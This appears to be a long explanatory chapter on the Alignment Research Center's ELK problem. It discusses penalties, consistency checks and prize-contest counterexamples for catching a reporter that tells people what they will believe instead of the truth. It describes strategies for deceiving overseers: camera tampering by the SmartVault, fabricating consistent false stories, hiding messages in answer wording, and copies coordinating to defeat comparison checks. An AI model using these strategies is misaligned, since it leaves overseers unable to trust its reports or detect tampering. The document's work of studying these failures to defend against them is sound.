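The time penalty doesn't count anything the predictor has already computed, including its finished forecast of the footage. The simulator depends on that forecast, which the predictor computes last. The translator can use values computed earlier, such as the diamond's location. Christiano and colleagues call the later values "downstream" and suggest penalizing reporters that depend on them.

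The reporter chooses which of the predictor's values to read. The penalty is then

penalty = steps the predictor needs to compute those values + steps the reporter takes

The penalty needs both terms. If it counted only the predictor's steps, a reporter could avoid the penalty by reading the predictor's inputs, which take no steps to compute, and redoing the whole computation itself. The penalty is similar to attaching a reporter to every layer of a neural network and preferring the reporters attached to earlier layers.

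ARC's pseudocode gets the same effect more simply. The predictor uses random numbers to generate a possible course of events, and the reporter receives only those numbers, the early footage and the actions. The reporter has to recompute any other value it needs, and later values take more work because they depend on earlier ones. An ordinary penalty on the reporter's running time then covers both terms.

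### The screen that rips

Christiano and colleagues support the penalty with a hypothetical example. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves. Long afterwards the screen rips, and anyone watching can see that the diamond is gone. People can label this footage correctly, so it can be part of the training data.

Both reporters answer that the diamond is gone. The translator can answer once the predictor has predicted the theft. The simulator has to wait for the rest of the footage, because a person's answer depends on whether a clue appears before the end.

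Suppose the footage lasts 100 minutes, the predictor's 10¹³ nodes are spread evenly over it, and each node takes one step to compute. The theft happens by minute 10, and the screen rips in the last minute. The other figures are the same as in the first table.

| | Predictor's steps | Reporter's steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Human simulator | 10¹³ | 10⁹ | about 10¹³ |

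The simulator was a hundred times faster than the translator when only the reporter's steps counted. Now it takes about nine times as many steps in total as the translator. Choosing a larger predictor no longer helps the breaker, because the simulator's total also grows in proportion to the predictor's size. The simulator described so far is therefore not admissible in this world, even if every training question needs only easy inference.

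### The robber who tampers first

The breaker needs a bad reporter that answers before the end of the footage. When the predictor is very large, a reporter does best to read the predictor's values gradually from the beginning and stop as soon as its confidence in the answer is high enough. It can also look for arguments that settle the question early, for example by running a faster and less accurate model of what will happen next.

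Such arguments are worth a lot of effort to find. Suppose a search for one takes a billion steps and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, but each success saves the predictor nine trillion steps. The average saving is nine billion steps per search, nine times the number of steps the search takes.

An honest reporter looks for an argument that the diamond will stay in the room, and answers "yes" when it finds one. A bad reporter can stop earlier, because it also answers "yes" when it finds an argument that people will believe the diamond is there, whether or not it is.

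Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond safe on its pedestal. The robber is competent enough to leave no clue, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. At the moment of tampering, it may still be unclear whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that nobody watching will believe it did. The bad reporter stops reasoning at that point and answers that the diamond is safe, which is wrong if the robber then steals it.

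The SmartVault itself, and not only a robber, could do the tampering. A planner that searches for actions to which the reporter gives a reassuring answer might find this kind of tampering, because the reporter fails to report it.

### When the shortcut pays

The bad reporter is admissible only if its shortcut saves enough time in training, where its answers must also be right. This can happen if people settle their beliefs early and those beliefs turn out to be true.

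Suppose that in one training example out of 1,000, the camera freezes at minute 10 on a picture of the diamond, and nobody notices. A robber is in the building but gives up at minute 60 without taking anything. People label the diamond as safe, which is correct. The honest reporter has to follow events until minute 60, while the bad one stops at minute 10 and saves 50 minutes' worth of the predictor's work, or five trillion steps. This saves an average of five billion steps per question over all the examples. If looking for the shortcut takes a billion steps each time, the bad reporter uses four billion fewer steps per question on average than the honest one.

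Deleting the shortcut leaves a shorter honest reporter, just as deleting the "banana" exception does. But this reporter is slower than the one with the shortcut, so the objection to the "banana" example doesn't apply here when running time is penalized.

The builder could therefore penalize length as well. Suppose the shortcut makes the reporter 6,329 bits longer, since it needs a model of what people will believe, and each step counts as 0.000001 bits. Saving four billion steps then offsets only 4,000 bits, so the honest reporter has the lower total penalty. But with a predictor ten times as large, the shortcut saves 49 billion steps, even after subtracting the steps used by the search. This offsets 49,000 bits, so the bad reporter again has the lower penalty.

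Removing the frozen-camera examples from the training data would also remove the incentive, but the developers would have to find them first. Nobody noticed that the camera had frozen, and the labels are correct, so checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

Another option is to stop the reporter from choosing what to read as it goes along. Some contest entries let it read only a small, fixed set of the predictor's values for each question, hoping these would be enough to answer honestly. The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of statements in some internal language, and that the position of a given fact might depend on what the predictor happened to detect first. An honest reporter would then have to search for the fact. Once the builder allows the search, the reporter can again stop as soon as it has predicted what people will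 believe.

The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a different warning sign. The method would use examples without tampering to find the normal reason the diamond keeps appearing on camera, then test whether that reason still applies to a new case. If the robber tampers first, the test could raise the alarm as soon as the camera stops depending on the diamond, before anyone knows whether the theft will happen.

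## Using consistency checks to slow a bad reporter

The time penalty fails if the human simulator can answer every training question with a fixed amount of inference. A builder can try to give the simulator more work by checking that its answers to different inputs are consistent. It may be easy to make up a false story about one night at the vault, but it is harder to make up one that also fits the reporter's accounts of thousands of other nights.

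Christiano and colleagues propose running the same predictor on many inputs during training and having people look for suspicious patterns in the reporter's answers. Training then penalizes the reporter more for more suspicious patterns. People don't need to know any of the right answers, so the checks can include plans too complicated for anyone to label.

### What people would compare

The simplest check uses two plans that are almost the same. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a picture of the diamond in both plans, but the picture is slightly crooked in one and straight in the other. The human simulator reports tampering only for the crooked picture. A person who sees both answers may suspect that it reports tampering only when people could have spotted it themselves.

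This check works only if the hidden attack has a clumsier version that people can detect. In a follow-up post, the Alignment Research Center describes this as one of two hopes behind several other proposals. The hope is that actions that tamper covertly resemble actions that tamper visibly.

A more general check is statistical. In the pseudocode by Christiano and colleagues, the training program samples many situations, runs the reporter on the same question for each, and counts the answers. A person then judges how plausible the totals are. Rough knowledge can be enough for this, such as knowing that one event makes another more likely, or that a certain probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Most random questions would reveal nothing, so Christiano and colleagues suggest searching for the ones most likely to expose a bad reporter.

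### Why this is an argument about speed

The human simulator processes each input separately. If people compare inputs, a bad reporter also has to account for the inputs they might compare with the current one, without information about which inputs those are.

Suppose inputs can differ in 30 yes-or-no details, which allows about a billion different inputs. In the earlier figures, the simulator took a billion steps per input and the translator took 100 billion. A simulator that considers 100 inputs before answering only ties with the translator. If it has to consider all of them, it needs about 10¹⁸ steps, or ten million times as many as the translator. The translator needs no extra steps, because all its answers come from the same model of the world. (A limit on the reporter's size again rules out a table that stores the whole false story.)

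Christiano and colleagues compare this to interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover. The prover tries to make the verifier accept a claim whether or not it is true. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question using polynomial space, which is memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The verifier therefore can't use a single prover to confirm claims that take more memory than that to check.

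With two provers who can't communicate, the verifier can confirm many more claims. It is like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. They may agree on a story beforehand, but neither knows what the detective is asking the other, so the story has to cover every pair of questions the detective might choose. Working out the best such story generally can't be done even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore the best policy for a much broader class of problems. (Two provers who cooperate but can't communicate are also far more useful to the verifier than two who compete.)

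In the SmartVault, the provers are copies of the reporter running on different inputs, and the verifier is the person comparing their answers. The copies have the same parameters, which is like provers agreeing on a story beforehand. The analogy is weaker for the verifier, because a theorist can prove that a particular series of questions will catch false claims, but the person here has only their own beliefs about the world, some of which are wrong.

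A forum user called Noumero questioned whether the copies would be unable to communicate. A sufficiently capable AI might realise that people are comparing its copies and get around the test, for example by leaving hints for the other copies in its surroundings. This objection is about an AI that actively works against its training, so it applies to many other training methods too. The rest of the argument assumes that the copies are isolated.

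### A correlation that gives the simulator away

Christiano and colleagues work through one statistical check in detail. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Over some range of plans, the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2 percent of the time. (These chances would be unrealistically high for random plans, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

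Some of the plans have a harmless-looking property X. For example, the vault may repeatedly read one location in the computer's memory, which corrupts nearby locations and helps it take control of the camera. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering at 49 percent when X is present. A person can notice X but doesn't know that it matters, so they still put the chance at 1 percent. Both put the chance of stopping the robber at 1 percent. Given X, the predictor therefore puts the chance that the diamond looks safe at about 50 percent, and the person puts it at about 2 percent.

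Whenever the diamond looks safe, the human simulator reasons, as the person would, that the vault either stopped the robber or tampered with the camera. These seemed equally likely beforehand, so each now has a probability of about 50 percent. The person expected both to happen only 0.01 percent of the time, which is 0.5 percent of the cases where the diamond looks safe.

The diamond looks safe in only half of the plans with X, so the simulator's overall figures are half as large:

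P(tampering | X) = 50% × 50% = 25%

P(safe | X) = 50% × 50% = 25%

P(both | X) = 50% × 0.5% = 0.25%

Two unrelated events that each happen 25 percent of the time would happen together about 6.25 percent of the time, which is 25 times the simulator's figure of 0.25 percent. Christiano and colleagues give the simulator's figure as 0.5 percent, which appears to be the probability when the diamond looks safe. Their two figures of 25 percent cover all plans with X. Using 0.25 percent instead makes the anti-correlation stronger, which slightly helps the builder.

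The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, which are 49 percent for tampering and 1 percent for safety. If the two are independent in the predictor's model, the probability of both is 0.49 percent. The two reporters' unrounded figures compare as follows.

| Outcome when X is present | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, and the diamond is safe | 0.49% | 0.25% |
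| Tampering, and the diamond is gone | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| No tampering, and the diamond is safe | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| No tampering, and the diamond is gone | 50.49% | 50.49% |

Both reporters give the same total for how often the diamond looks safe (the first three rows), but they divide it differently among those rows. According to the simulator, the diamond is safe in 1 percent of the plans with tampering and 33 percent of those without it. According to the translator, it is safe in 1 percent of both groups. A person who doesn't understand X can still ask why tampering makes such a difference to the diamond's safety in the simulator's answers.

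### When the correlation appears

The simulator's anti-correlation comes from the person's surprise at how often the diamond looks safe. Let a and b be the person's probabilities for tampering and safety, let q be the probability they give to the diamond looking safe, and let p be the predictor's probability for the same thing, all given X. If the person treats tampering and safety as independent, the simulator reports

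P(tampering) = pa/q

P(safe) = pb/q

P(both) = pab/q

Dividing the third by the product of the first two gives q/p, which is 2/50, or 1/25, in the example. If the person and the predictor expect the diamond to look safe equally often, the ratio is 1 and the simulator shows no correlation. If the person expects this more often than the predictor does, the ratio is above 1 and the correlation is positive.

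The check therefore has to determine which way the person is wrong before it can penalize the right kind of correlation. Christiano and colleagues would ask the reporter, for each of many inputs, whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The answers show how often the diamond looks safe when X is present, and people can compare this with what they expected. They must be able to recognise X in a plan, which may take a lot of work, but they don't have to know what X does.

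The translator's two events might not be independent either. The vault might have the resources to stop the robber or to tamper, but not both. Christiano and colleagues write in a footnote that the simulator will always show the larger negative correlation if the diamond looks safe more often than the person expects. That claim seems too strong. Suppose that when X is present the vault stops the robber 25 percent of the time, tampers 25 percent of the time, and never does both. The diamond still looks safe half the time, so the simulator's answers stay the same and it reports both events in 0.25 percent of cases. The translator correctly reports that they never happen together, so the check penalizes it slightly more than it penalizes the simulator.

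Such cases are probably uncommon, because they require an anti-correlation in the world that people don't expect and that is even larger than the one the simulator creates. Across many properties, unexpected correlations in the world should be positive about as often as negative. The builder should therefore average many checks rather than rely on any single one.

### Whether a false story can pass

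Instead of defending the plain human simulator, the breaker can now propose a bad reporter whose strategy is to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues ask whether some dishonest strategy of this kind would succeed, and whether it would take little computation to carry out.

They suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. In practice, several stories often fit everything people have seen, and people choose between them partly by preferring simple theories that have worked before.

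The diamond example contains a false story of this kind. Suppose a reporter swaps the translator's two figures, so that X gives a 49 percent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering. The two events are still independent, and the diamond looks safe as often as before. This reporter passes the correlation check but describes the vault's attack on the camera as a very effective defence against robbers.

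People could add other checks, such as checks on what else should happen when the vault stops a robber. But the Alignment Research Center noted after its prize contest that if tampering is possible, the observations always leave many facts undetermined, including whether tampering took place.

Christiano and colleagues also sketch how a bad reporter might find a passable story without knowing the truth:

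1. It runs the human simulator to get a first set of probabilities.
2. It looks for a property of the current input, such as X, that would make the simulator's answers to two other questions suspiciously correlated.
3. It works out whether the correlation would be positive or negative.
4. It changes its probabilities to push the correlation the other way, without changing what it says about the footage.
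5. It repeats this for other properties until it has removed enough of the suspicious correlations.

With the figures in the table, the reporter could raise the probability of tampering and safety occurring together from 0.25 to 8.4 percent and lower the probability of each occurring alone to 20.6 percent. Each would then have a total probability of about 29 percent, and since 29 percent of 29 percent is about 8.4 percent, the two would look independent. The diamond would still look safe 49.5 percent of the time, but the reporter would now report that it is safe in 29 percent of cases, when the true figure is 1 percent.

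The cheating reporter may even look more consistent than the honest one. People have some systematically mistaken beliefs, so an honest reporter will sometimes describe a pattern they find implausible. The cheating reporter can instead produce whichever correlations people find reassuring. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this problem is fatal to consistency checks.

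### The intermediate model

Most of the cheating reporter's work depends on the human's model, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. The exception is the third step, which is to find out whether people expect the diamond to look safe too often or too rarely when X is present. The obvious method is to run the predictor on several inputs with X, but that would be far too slow, because even one run takes longer than translating an answer.

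Christiano and colleagues let the bad reporter use a smaller model instead. If the human's Bayes net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹²N, there might be an intermediate model of size 2N that is somewhat better than the human's. If the intermediate model disagrees with the human about X, the human is probably wrong. The reporter can then choose which way to correct without running the predictor.

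Suppose running a model takes one step per unit of size, and the translator reads 1 percent of the predictor.

| Task | Steps |
|---|---|
| Run the intermediate model 1,000 times | 2,000N |
| Translate one answer | 10¹⁰N |
| Run the predictor once | 10¹²N |

The translation takes five million times as many steps as the thousand runs. The reporter also has to do inference in the human's net, but if that is as easy as the breaker assumed when arguing against the time penalty, the number of steps it takes doesn't grow with the predictor either.

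A builder may doubt that such a small model would be good enough. The model might recognize the memory trick but not a more unusual attack that only the full predictor can predict. If people ran their checks on plans that use the unusual attack, the cheating reporter would fail because it couldn't identify which correlations to hide, while the translator would pass. It is hard to see why a model of size 2N should find most of the mistakes that a model of size 10¹²N could.

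The breaker can answer that the cheating reporter needs only a rough idea of each mistake to remove most of the resulting correlation. The largest mistakes produce the most suspicious correlations, and a slightly better model may well find those mistakes first. The cheating reporter can also fail some checks and still win because it saves so much time. If it fails 20 more checks than the translator, at a penalty of 1 each, and the time it saves is worth 5, the translator wins. But with a predictor ten times as large, the time saved is worth about 50, so the cheating reporter wins unless it also fails many more checks.

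The builder could rank reporters by consistency first and use speed only to break ties, so that no speed advantage could make up for a failed check. But a cheating reporter would still win if it looked more consistent than the honest one, so this rule helps only if the checks reliably give the honest reporter the best score. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this seems difficult while people's own beliefs contain errors.

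### What each side still has to show

Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some check would give direct translation a large speed advantage. They describe the cheating strategy as a rough sketch. To be sure it works, they would want to write out both the checks and the strategy precisely and confirm that the bad reporter gets a low loss.

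They hoped the builder could at least force a typical bad reporter to use direct translation internally, by combining consistency checks with penalties on running time and on the use of late values from the predictor. They found this plausible but put the probability below 50 percent.

The counterexamples to the time penalty and to consistency checks both require inference in the human's net to be easy enough, but the second also requires a small model that is good at finding people's mistakes. A judge can accept that both conditions could hold and still note that the checks made the breaker's task harder.

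To win, the builder would need a specific set of checks on which the honest translator scores at least as well as any cheating reporter, despite the errors in people's beliefs. The builder would also have to show that producing any false story that passes the checks takes more computation than translating, however large the predictor becomes. Besides the plain human simulator and reporters that run the whole predictor to find people's mistakes, the argument has to cover reporters that use models needing less computation, unless the builder can show that no such model would be good enough. Christiano and colleagues had no general recipe for such checks, just as they had none for hard questions.

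## Judging variants of a bad model: the 2022 prize contest

At the start of 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to play the builder. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample it had published. Many contestants proposed a test that the plain human simulator would fail, and the judges often replied with a modified simulator that would pass. This reply works only if the modification doesn't add too much complexity or computation.

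### The overhead rule

The Alignment Research Center used the same argument against several kinds of entry. If human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation, a somewhat more complicated simulator is still simpler and faster than the translator. Let s be the plain simulator, t the best direct translator, and k the overhead, meaning the penalty that the modification adds. Suppose the modified simulator answers every training question correctly and does as well as the translator on the builder's new test. It is then admissible if

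R(s) + k ≤ R(t)

In the earlier example, the simulator takes 6,329 bits and the translator takes 60,000, so the breaker can add up to 53,671 bits of overhead before the simulator becomes longer than the translator. The breaker can also choose a larger predictor, which lengthens the translator but not the plain simulator. Whether this helps depends on how the overhead grows with the size of the predictor.

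| Overhead | Modified simulator if the translator takes 60,000 bits | Modified simulator if the translator takes 600,000 bits | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 bits | 8,329 | 8,329 | in both worlds |
| 95% of the translator's length | 63,329 | 576,329 | only in the larger world |
| The translator's full length | 66,329 | 606,329 | in neither |

A fixed overhead doesn't help the builder once the translator is long enough. Even with an overhead of 95 percent, the translator only needs to be 126,580 bits long. But a modified simulator that has to contain a whole translator is longer than the translator in every world.

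The same test applies to running time. The breaker is safest in a world where the simulator is both much shorter and much faster, because the builder then can't reverse the result by changing how many bits each step counts for. A builder who wants the overhead to grow without limit has a better chance with steps than with bits. A respondent in the contest comments explained that reusing the predictor's work can save the translator at most as many bits as the human's model contains, but that the steps saved have no such limit (Alignment Research Center).

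### The contest's hard world

Contestants had to either assume that the world might have all of the following features or argue that some were impossible or incompatible. The list comes from the Alignment Research Center, and the right-hand column shows how the breaker can use each feature.

| Feature | Use to the breaker |
|---|---|
| The predictor and the human can see the world so differently that translation is arbitrarily complex | The translator is long |
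| The human's net is simpler than the predictor's, by as much as the breaker likes | The simulator is short by comparison |
| Each human variable depends on a fixed share of an arbitrarily large predictor | The translator is slow |
| Inference in the human's net is easy enough for any question people can think of | The simulator is fast |
| A reporter can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true | A dishonest shortcut saves time |
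| The predictor has a description shorter than the human's net | A simulator can memorise the predictor cheaply |
| Some plans tamper with the sensors without looking suspicious | People can't label the tampering |
| After the tampering, perhaps no further action would reveal it | Experiments don't help |
| These plans may have nothing recognisable in common with plans whose tampering people can detect | Comparing plans doesn't help |

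A strategy earned at least $5,000 if the breaker had to specify something new about the test case to defeat it. The strategy didn't have to solve ELK or be new to ARC. If the breaker could defeat an entry without any substantial new assumption, it received an honorable mention of $1,000 at most. Entries therefore did better the more the breaker had to assume to defeat them.

### Can all the features hold at once?

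An enormous predictor can have a short description, as the Game of Life shows, but the starting conditions may make this impossible in a world with people in it.

The Game of Life lacks another of the features, because whether a D is at a certain place depends only on nearby cells, which make up a smaller share of the grid as the grid grows. The Alignment Research Center mentions the Game of Life as a case in which a small neighbourhood might be enough to answer a question. The breaker might fix this by letting the objects grow with the grid, or by having the predictor derive a very long list of statements from a few rules and store them in an unpredictable order, so that the translator has to search much of the list. But a breaker who relies on all nine features should be ready to show them together in one example.

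Short descriptions of the two nets also limit how long the translator has to be. Suppose the predictor's net takes 3,000 bits to describe, the human's takes 6,000, and a 1,000-bit rule is enough to recognise the right correspondence between them. A program containing all three could search for the correspondence, so the translator would never need more than about 10,000 bits, however large the predictor is. The plain simulator would still be shorter, but a modified simulator with more than 3,671 bits of overhead would be longer.

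The breaker can deny that any such rule exists, and the builder hasn't produced one. The search could also take so long that a penalty on running time would exclude it. But if the penalty counts only length, the breaker can't assume that the translator can be arbitrarily long when both nets are short.

The features about tampering come from Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which gives a deliberately extreme example. An AI commits in advance to a hash of its next 50,000 actions. The hash is a short code that changes if any of the actions changes. The AI then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if its actions don't match the hash. Altering action 34,279 would therefore shut the AI down, rather than produce a slightly different plan in which people could see the tampering.

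A builder could object that an AI that cuts its cameras off from the world also loses its own view of the world. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that the AI may have built other tools by then, or may hide the information it needs in a video that looks innocent to people. ARC claims only that such failures are possible, and leaves the builder to show that they aren't. ARC never proved that all nine features can occur together, and its rules didn't require it to.

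A commenter on the contest suggested training the predictor to use human concepts, which would avoid the hard world altogether. But a predictor trained that way might forecast less well than its competitors. Using more compute to train the reporter is less of a problem. According to a reply reproduced by the Alignment Research Center, if training the reporter takes 10 percent as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's compute only raises this to 20 percent.

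### Random answers and scrambled simulators

Some contestants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary. Suppose the footage looks the same whether a guard behind a door is awake or asleep. The human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while the translator's answer changes with the predictor's internal state. A builder could therefore favour reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in that state.

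The breaker's variant uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds a person would consider possible. If the person thinks the guard is as likely to be awake as asleep, the reporter answers "awake" half the time. Its answers vary a great deal but don't depend on whether the guard is actually awake. The variant adds a short procedure for drawing a random sample. If that takes 200 bits, the simulator grows to 6,529 bits. The breaker needs no new assumption, so the best of these entries received honorable mentions.

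Other contestants tried to detect the simulator by looking for the human model inside it. One method trains a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalises the reporter if the second model succeeds. Another measures how much the reporter would have to change to predict people well. Both methods have to distinguish predicting people from answering questions correctly, for example by testing predictions of what people answer when unsure.

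The variant here is a scrambled simulator, like the one that defeated the repaired penalty on working with many predictors. Its human model is too hard to extract for the second model to use. The Alignment Research Center notes that many researchers consider a very strong form of scrambling plausible, and that simpler forms would be enough to defeat these entries.

Scrambling requires more code and computation than random sampling. If it triples the simulator's length and makes it 50 times slower, the scrambled simulator takes 18,987 bits and 50 billion steps. It is still admissible, because the translator in the 10¹³-node world takes 60,000 bits and 100 billion steps. If scrambling made the simulator 200 times slower, it would take longer than the translator in that world, and the breaker would need a larger predictor.

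### Messages hidden in the answers

By far the most common approach among the winning entries was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. In the usual version, the second AI sees the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal values. The human simulator's answers contain only what a person would infer from the footage, so they should help the second AI less than the translator's answers do.

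A bad reporter can help the second AI by sending it a hidden message. If there are eight ways to word "yes", the choice of wording carries three bits, so 1,000 answers can carry 3,000 bits. When people don't know the answer to a question, the reporter can also answer arbitrarily and encode the message in the pattern of its answers. These codes take very little computation, and the Alignment Research Center thinks such channels are almost always available. Entries with no defence against them got an honorable mention.

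Better entries allowed only a few possible answers and checked them for consistency. The reporter then has to encode its message by choosing a whole possible world whose details all fit together. This could be very slow. If the reporter tries worlds at random until one encodes a 40-bit message, and each attempt takes 1,000 steps, it needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average, or 10,000 times as many as the translator.

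The breaker can avoid this overhead if some facts can vary without affecting anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can exclude obviously irrelevant questions, but not the question of whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The footage may not settle that either, so the reporter might answer it in whichever way best conveys its message. ARC considered the existence of such low-overhead codes a substantial new assumption and awarded prizes.

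A related strategy has the predictor hand part of its work to an assistant AI that reasons with the human's net. The reporter has to translate the predictor's state for the assistant, which should reward honest translation. But the reporter could instead describe a made-up room with a computer whose output supposedly decides what happens next. The assistant would then work out that output, which could be the result of any calculation useful to the predictor.

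### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant known as P, won prizes for proposals to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state should contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the footage. This is meant to stop the reporter from working out in detail what a person would believe.

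The breaker moves the human simulation into the compression step. The compressor calculates how likely a person would think each combination of answers is, and gives likely combinations short codes. If a person is 99 percent sure that the diamond is safe, an ideal code uses about 0.015 bits for "safe" and 6.6 bits for "stolen". This method copies people's mistakes, and it compresses better than honest translation because it discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to them.

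This time the overhead may be too high. With 100 yes-or-no questions there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations of answers, and the simplest method goes through them all. That number doesn't depend on the predictor, so in principle the breaker could choose a predictor so large that translating it takes even longer. But if the translator reads 1 percent of the predictor's nodes, the predictor would need about 1.3 × 10³² nodes, and a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about four million years to make one forecast with it.

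The breaker therefore needs a shortcut. If people regard the 100 facts as unrelated, for example, the compressor can encode each one separately. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that such shortcuts exist only in some settings and that the proposal does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. It expects the best compressor in practice to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. A judge can accept this counterexample for a world with a shortcut, but shouldn't extend it to every world in which the plain simulator needs few resources.

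### Extrapolating to better evaluators

Another family of proposals uses a series of increasingly careful human evaluators, H(1), H(2) and so on, whose judgements eventually become correct. The developers train the reporter on labels from the first N evaluators and hope it generalizes to the truth.

The bad model might instead simulate a later evaluator, H(M), that is better than any that supplied labels but still misses some tampering. Suppose simulating H(10), the last evaluator in the training data, takes 7,000 bits, and simulating H(15) takes 8,000. If H(15) answers every training question correctly but misses the transistor attack, its simulator is admissible because it is simpler than the 60,000-bit translator. The argument fails if every evaluator good enough to fit the labels either notices all the tampering or takes more bits to simulate than the translator takes.

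The builder can attach the evaluator's number to each label, so that the reporter has to reproduce the particular mistakes of H(1), H(2) and the rest. A reporter that simulates only H(15) then does badly. The developers could later ask for evaluator 1,000's answer. But the Alignment Research Center expects the simplest reporter to model how the developers produced the data for each number. No real label carries the number 1,000, so the most likely explanation for it might be an accident, and the reporter would answer on that basis.

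### A sequence of reporters

Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. The penalty applies only to the difference between one reporter and the next. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because each update needed to preserve honesty is small.

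Suppose the 60,000-bit translator develops over 120 stages that each add 500 bits. Switching to a human simulator at any stage takes 6,329 bits, so the honest update is always smaller, even though the final translator is far longer than the simulator. The overhead rule has to compare the number of bits needed for a switch with the number the translator adds at a single stage.

The breaker needs a stage where the translator's complexity increases sharply. The predictor might acquire a second, very different way of forecasting, as if a predictor that modeled individual cells in the Game of Life began to model moving objects as well. It gives the new method very little weight at first, so its forecasts change smoothly, but the translator still has to add a complete translation of the new method. If that takes 20,000 bits, simulating a person whenever the predictor uses the new method takes fewer.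 The resulting reporter is honest about only part of what the predictor knows.

A builder can reply that the predictor may learn to translate between its own two methods, and that the reporter could reuse that translation. The Alignment Research Center answers that the predictor might improve its forecasts more by using the same bits for the new method. This answer adds a second assumption to the sudden jump, and it concerns what makes a predictor accurate rather than what makes a reporter simple or fast.

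### Changing the predictor instead of the simulator

For some entries, the breaker changed the predictor rather than the human simulator. Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. For example, a robber might put up a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth, while the translator gives nearly the same answers on the ninth and tenth.

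The developers would have to use the change in the predictor's state to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" makes a tiny change to the state but a large change to the world it describes. The translator's answers then change sharply, while the simulator's may change less. The simulator has no overhead in this case, but the breaker had to make a new assumption about the predictor.

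Abram Demski's entry searches for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give a different answer, reruns the later computation, and asks the reporter further questions. People then check whether the new answers are consistent with each other. The breaker's variant of the bad reporter normally simulates a person, but it also monitors one fixed part of the state. If that part looks altered, the reporter treats the change as describing a hypothetical situation and simulates a person reasoning about it. Altering that part takes a much smaller change than altering what a translator would report, so the search chooses it and the answers pass the check.

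### Fuzzy judgements and added pessimism

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. The honorable mentions made up $24,000 of that, so the average prize was about $7,800. The largest prize was $20,000, and nobody won the $50,000 offered for the most promising new ideas.

A breaker who may keep adding assumptions can seem impossible to beat. One contestant proposed training a reporter on a weak evaluator's labels and rewarding it for correcting that evaluator's mistakes. The reporter would never see the strongest evaluator's labels, so the contestant asked how it could learn to simulate that evaluator. A respondent answered that, in the worst case, training might find this ability more easily than direct translation, and compared training to drawing reporters at random from a giant barrel until one performed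 perfectly. The contestant replied, "It's your game, you get to make the rules" (Alignment Research Center).

If the strategy includes a penalty, the barrel allows the breaker too many reporters. For example, it contains the "banana" reporter, which a length penalty excludes. Saying that simulating the strongest evaluator "happens to be easier" means claiming that its overhead is small, and a judge can ask for a world where that is true.

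ARC also limited its pessimism. It would have accepted a strategy that relied on chance and failed with a small probability in every world. It would also have paid $50,000 for a strategy whose only weakness was the kind of escape from training that Noumero described. The reply explaining this called the choice of which counterexamples to tackle first a "complicated aesthetic judgment".

The complaint is stronger when applied to the awards. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls, used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and made mistakes it had no time to correct. For example, it was unsure whether a counterexample with the same structure as an old one counted as new. Timing also mattered, because later entries had to address any counterexample ARC had already posted in the comments.

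Anyone can check how much a counterexample assumes, and its validity doesn't depend on who won prize money. The random reporter counterexample requires only the gap between simulator and translator that is already on the list, so a builder who rejects it has to dispute that gap. The compressor counterexample also requires an efficient way to encode what people believe. Until the breaker describes one for the questions the builder uses, that counterexample shows only that the strategy could fail in some other setting.

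## Whether trained networks follow these measures

A judge can correctly rank two reporters by bits or steps and still be wrong about which one training would produce. Using the ranking to predict the result assumes that training finds the model with the lowest total loss. In practice, training may not find that model, and gradient descent may be biased toward some models in ways that the builder's loss doesn't include.

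The builder chooses an explicit penalty and knows its formula. The built-in bias of gradient descent comes from the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the training procedure. It acts alongside any penalty, and a builder who adds none relies on it alone. Suppose the penalty favours the direct translator by 5 units, while the built-in bias favours the human simulator by the equivalent of 8. Training then tends to produce the simulator, even though the translator has the lower total loss.

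### How strongly networks favour simple functions

The best recent evidence on this bias comes from very small networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits records a network's output for every combination. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

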